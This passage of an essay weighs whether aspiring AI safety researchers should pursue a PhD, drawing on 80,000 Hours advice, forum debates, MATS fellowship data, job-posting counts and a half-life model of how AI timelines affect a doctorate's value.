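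80,000 Hours supports the default by pointing out that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of them trained when there were few other ways into the field, and doctoral admissions select people who might have done well anywhere. 80,000 Hours also says that contributors can become leads, and that some large labs hardly separate the two roles any more.

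Getting in also takes time. According to the same review, applicants to a top-20 machine learning program probably need a first-author workshop paper and a co-authored paper at a major conference, and may have to spend a year or two as a research assistant first. Critch's advice on choosing a program doesn't cover this stage.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, seemed to offer a much faster route in an interview that, according to the EA Forum, took place on 7 May 2026. He says in 80,000 Hours' transcript that people have moved into the field within months. They take a crash course, pick a broad way of contributing, ask people at organizations they like what would make them a strong candidate in three months, apply widely and do a project they can show to employers. He says those who get no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. An 80,000 Hours career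 advisor, who has written a guide to the same route, thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the change in three months.

This mostly doesn't contradict the older page, because Todd's route leads to a first job or fellowship anywhere in the field, including operations, communications and policy. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on answers from 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI. Several said a short course or fellowship can give talented people enough background to get hired, but they excluded technical research roles. None of these sources claims that three months can turn a graduate into a research lead.

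The two do disagree about urgency. The older page treats transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s and tells readers not to worry much about the delay. Todd takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within a couple of years.

### Learning to lead research

A machine learning researcher who had enjoyed their own PhD made a detailed case on LessWrong for doing one. The argument applies only to people who want to become research leads, which the researcher thinks typically takes about five years. The researcher says a PhD is not the best preparation for most other jobs in AI safety, including engineering.

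The main reason is feedback. Testing a research idea can easily take six months, so in five years a student would get about ten results from their own finished experiments, but around 250 judgments from taking a new idea to an experienced mentor every week. A mentor's judgment is only a prediction, but it comes with reasons, and the student can learn to anticipate it. The researcher advises taking ideas to other professors, post-docs and senior students too. At some point students will probably disagree with their advisor's judgment, which the researcher takes as a sign that they are on the way to leading research. Critch also recommended watching many productive researchers, but the researcher's aim here is for students to develop research taste.

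The other reason is autonomy. A student with a hands-off advisor has three to five years of funding to work on nearly any topic, which is long enough to try two or more risky agendas. Independent researchers have as much freedom but usually no mentor, and the researcher thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Contributors at a company may have excellent colleagues, but their managers usually choose what they work on. Still, the researcher recommends that some future doctoral students first spend a year or two in such a job, because people learn engineering faster at companies.

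The researcher says a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but teaches them very little about whether its success would matter for safety. They have to learn that from reading groups, workshops or internships with people who work on safety. The researcher also thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked program where nobody works on safety.

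One commenter thought this left out the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad methods. The commenter said PhDs can reward scientific fraud, encourage writing that sounds clever instead of clear, and make people possessive about ideas. The commenter thought a student who can't find an honest advisor who does good research would learn more from "almost any other job".

The researcher agreed that prospective students should question an advisor's current students closely and avoid bad labs "at all costs", but rejected the claim that almost any job is better than a mediocre PhD. Even an ordinary PhD teaches simple habits, such as comparing a new method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the result is. The researcher often finds these missing from the work of people in AI safety who have had neither a PhD nor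 close mentoring. Many students of mediocre advisors had also become fine researchers, although the researcher conceded that admissions might explain that. This is a good reply to the claim about other jobs, but it doesn't show that a mediocre PhD is worth five years, because a good manager could teach the same habits in much less time.

Another commenter, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, questioned how much practice students get. They estimated that developing and evaluating research programs usually takes less than 1% of a student's time, and said that most advisors are too stressed to do much training. If that is typical, only students with unusually attentive mentors would get the 250 judgments.

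Companies also train researchers. One commenter with no undergraduate degree had published machine learning papers without much mentoring, then joined OpenAI and got regular guidance from a manager and colleagues. This commenter warned against generalizing from their unusual case. Another offered to bet that industry labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. A third worried that academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry, which would undo some of the progress Critch reported at Berkeley in 2016.

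### A former student's case against

"Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD" is an essay by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. It also treats feedback as the most important factor in learning, but concludes that a PhD provides too little. Projects last months or years, and students find out only afterwards whether anyone will publish or use the work. They may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on their topic.

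The two writers are partly talking about different things. The researcher means a mentor's opinion of an idea, which can come weekly, and the former student means evidence that finished work succeeded. A company can provide both quickly if it uses the work. But the former student also says that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution, so an applicant with one excellent offer of either kind should probably take it.

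The former student's second complaint is that universities have little computing power and academics usually can't inspect the internals of the most advanced closed models. In the discussion under the essay, the former student called this a "medium-sized deal". Academics can test an idea on a small model and hope that someone with a larger budget adopts it, and they can do theory, build benchmarks or study how small models work internally. Even so, the former student regularly dropped ideas for experiments because they seemed to need too much computing power.

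Academics also work far from the people who might use their results. The former student thinks most academic safety papers have no effect in the real world, partly because they address problems that don't matter in practice. Staff at an AI company learn about safety problems as soon as they come up and can implement solutions themselves. This argument is strongest for work on current models. The former student accepts that companies shouldn't be expected to adopt fundamental research at once, since it may only provide material for later breakthroughs.

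The essay includes some substantial exceptions. A PhD gives people room to have ideas, watch them fail and develop research taste. Professors need one, and it adds credibility in AI governance and can provide a stable visa. It may also suit people who have tried and failed to get a job in AI safety, because middle- and upper-tier programs are often easier to get into. The researcher's case is weaker at such programs, though, since it depends on having excellent people nearby.

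One reader replied that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for someone without one, and that students can attend fellowships and training programs during it. The former student's plan fits this view fairly well. Before starting, they had committed to reviewing the decision later and leaving if it was no longer right, and were glad they did.

### Jobs and fellowships

Employers clearly want research skills, but the available figures don't show which jobs require a PhD. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyzed AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board had tagged 43% of them as needing research skills. The share was 86% at universities, 47% at nonprofits and 37% at AI labs, where more postings (49%) were tagged for information security. Many organizations also fill positions without advertising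 them, so the postings don't cover all hiring.

Fellowships have become the usual way for junior researchers to enter the field. MATS (2026), a nonprofit that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, advertised a ten-week program for autumn 2026 with a stipend of $5,000 a month, housing and meals, and $8,000 a month for computing. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page reports that about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts received it. Even with this extension, the program is much shorter than a PhD, but it addresses the former student's complaints about computing power and isolation.

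People can get into the MATS fellowship without a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* surveyed early fellows and found that the highest degree was a PhD for 20% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a bachelor's for 40%. About half were working or interning in AI safety, and another 29% were doing such research independently. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS, so a fellowship can also be preparation for a PhD.

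MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the first cohort of its own fellowship joined the company full time. But both programs choose from a large pool of strong applicants, and many of their fellows might have found such jobs anyway. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

People who finish a fellowship still face competition for jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Zurek counted 1,571 postings tagged as research over three years, or about 520 a year, which would mean four or five new fellows per posting. The ratio is rough, because one posting can lead to several hires and some people do more than one fellowship, but it suggests that a fellowship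 alone won't make a candidate stand out.

AI safety organizations are short of senior people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations had too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors, so they looked for hires who needed little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same demand for people who can lead work independently, whether they have years of experience or a few impressive projects.

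A PhD gives people years to become independent researchers, but it may not convince these employers by itself. The interviewees at MATS trusted a recommendation from a known AI safety researcher far more than credentials, and gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They also said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone can work without close supervision. A doctoral student would solve both problems by publishing good safety research with a supervisor known in the field, but research on an unrelated topic wouldn't help with either.

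The same interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to make research taste more valuable. That is a reason to train as a lead rather than a contributor, provided that human research taste stays useful long enough to justify the training.

### How much do timelines matter?

Timelines are estimates of when AI will transform society or outperform people at most work. Alex Lawsen (2023), then an advisor at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that a person's fit with a particular PhD usually matters more than timelines. Lawsen illustrated this with a public forecast that gave a 9% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. If work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves 41/91, or 45%, of a career's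 value. The delay would still be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

Lawsen considered even this too pessimistic about PhDs, because students do useful research during them. People who skip the PhD also spend their first years learning, often on a different career path, so they don't simply reach the same job six years sooner.

A commenter objected that early work may be worth much more than late work. They argued that the field was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so adding one person would make less difference later. They also argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten. Lawsen replied that researchers will understand the dangerous systems better shortly before those systems arrive, and that a larger field of junior researchers will need research leads more.

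The researcher who recommended PhDs wrote that, if AI was ten years away, someone could train for five years and contribute for five. A commenter replied that AI arriving within ten years might come next year, so people who expect this should perhaps start research as soon as possible.

A simple model illustrates how much this matters, though it isn't a forecast. Suppose AI has the same chance each year of ending the period in which a person's research is useful, and that this period has a half-life of h years. The chance that the period outlasts a five-year PhD is s = 2^(−5/h). Because the yearly risk is constant, s is also the share of the expected useful time that comes after the PhD. Let a year of direct work be worth 1, a year of the PhD q, and a year of work after it m. The PhD breaks even when q(1 − s) + ms = 1, so m must be at least (1 − q(1 − s))/s. The table also includes two other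 readings of "ten years".

| When the useful period ends | Share of useful time after the PhD | m needed if PhD years are worth nothing (q = 0) | m needed if they are worth half (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, half-life of 10 years | 71% | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Constant risk, half-life of 3 years | 31% | 3.17 | 2.09 |
| In exactly 10 years | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Within 10 years, every date equally likely | 25% | 4.00 | 2.50 |

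The commenter was right that the distinction matters, but it can make a PhD either harder or easier to justify. A PhD is much harder to justify if AI is certain to arrive within ten years than if it arrives in exactly ten. It is easier to justify if AI has a ten-year half-life, because the chance of having far more than ten years outweighs the chance of having fewer.

Another participant thought a PhD might plausibly make someone's research three times as good, since a few researchers produce much of the value. That would be enough in all but two of the table's cases, both of which assume the PhD years are worth nothing. But nobody in the discussion had measured the improvement, and m has to compare the graduate with the same person after five years of good work, during which they would also have improved. If early work is worth more, the required m is higher still. With a ten-year half-life,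 and work worth 10% more for each year earlier it is done, the required figures become 2.28 and 1.64.

The dates are very uncertain. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who applied this winter and started in autumn 2027 would still be in their first year then. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Todd cites in the 80,000 Hours transcript, gave a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, which leaves a substantial chance that it takes longer.

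OpenAI's date is a target, and people might still have useful safety work to do after AI can carry out most research. The three-year row best fits a student who expects OpenAI to meet that target and human research to stop mattering soon afterwards. A student who expects progress to slow down for decades might use a half-life of 20 years, which lowers the required figures to 1.19 and 1.09.

In 80,000 Hours' interview, Todd describes a fast scenario with AGI between about 2028 and 2030, a slower one in which AI automates AI research in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. He thinks young people should generally plan for the middle of this range, because they can do little now and might be 10 or 100 times as useful after a decade of experience. He thinks established people can concentrate on the fast scenario.

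A five-year PhD that starts in 2027 ends in 2032, after AGI arrives in Todd's fast scenario and around when research is automated in his slower one. In both scenarios, much of the PhD's value would have to come from work done during the degree. Critch's fallback of studying a neglected topic in one's free time is therefore riskier for AI safety students than it was in 2015, because they may graduate too late to use what they learned. This makes an offer from a supervisor who supports safety research considerably better than one from a supervisor who only allows it as a hobby.
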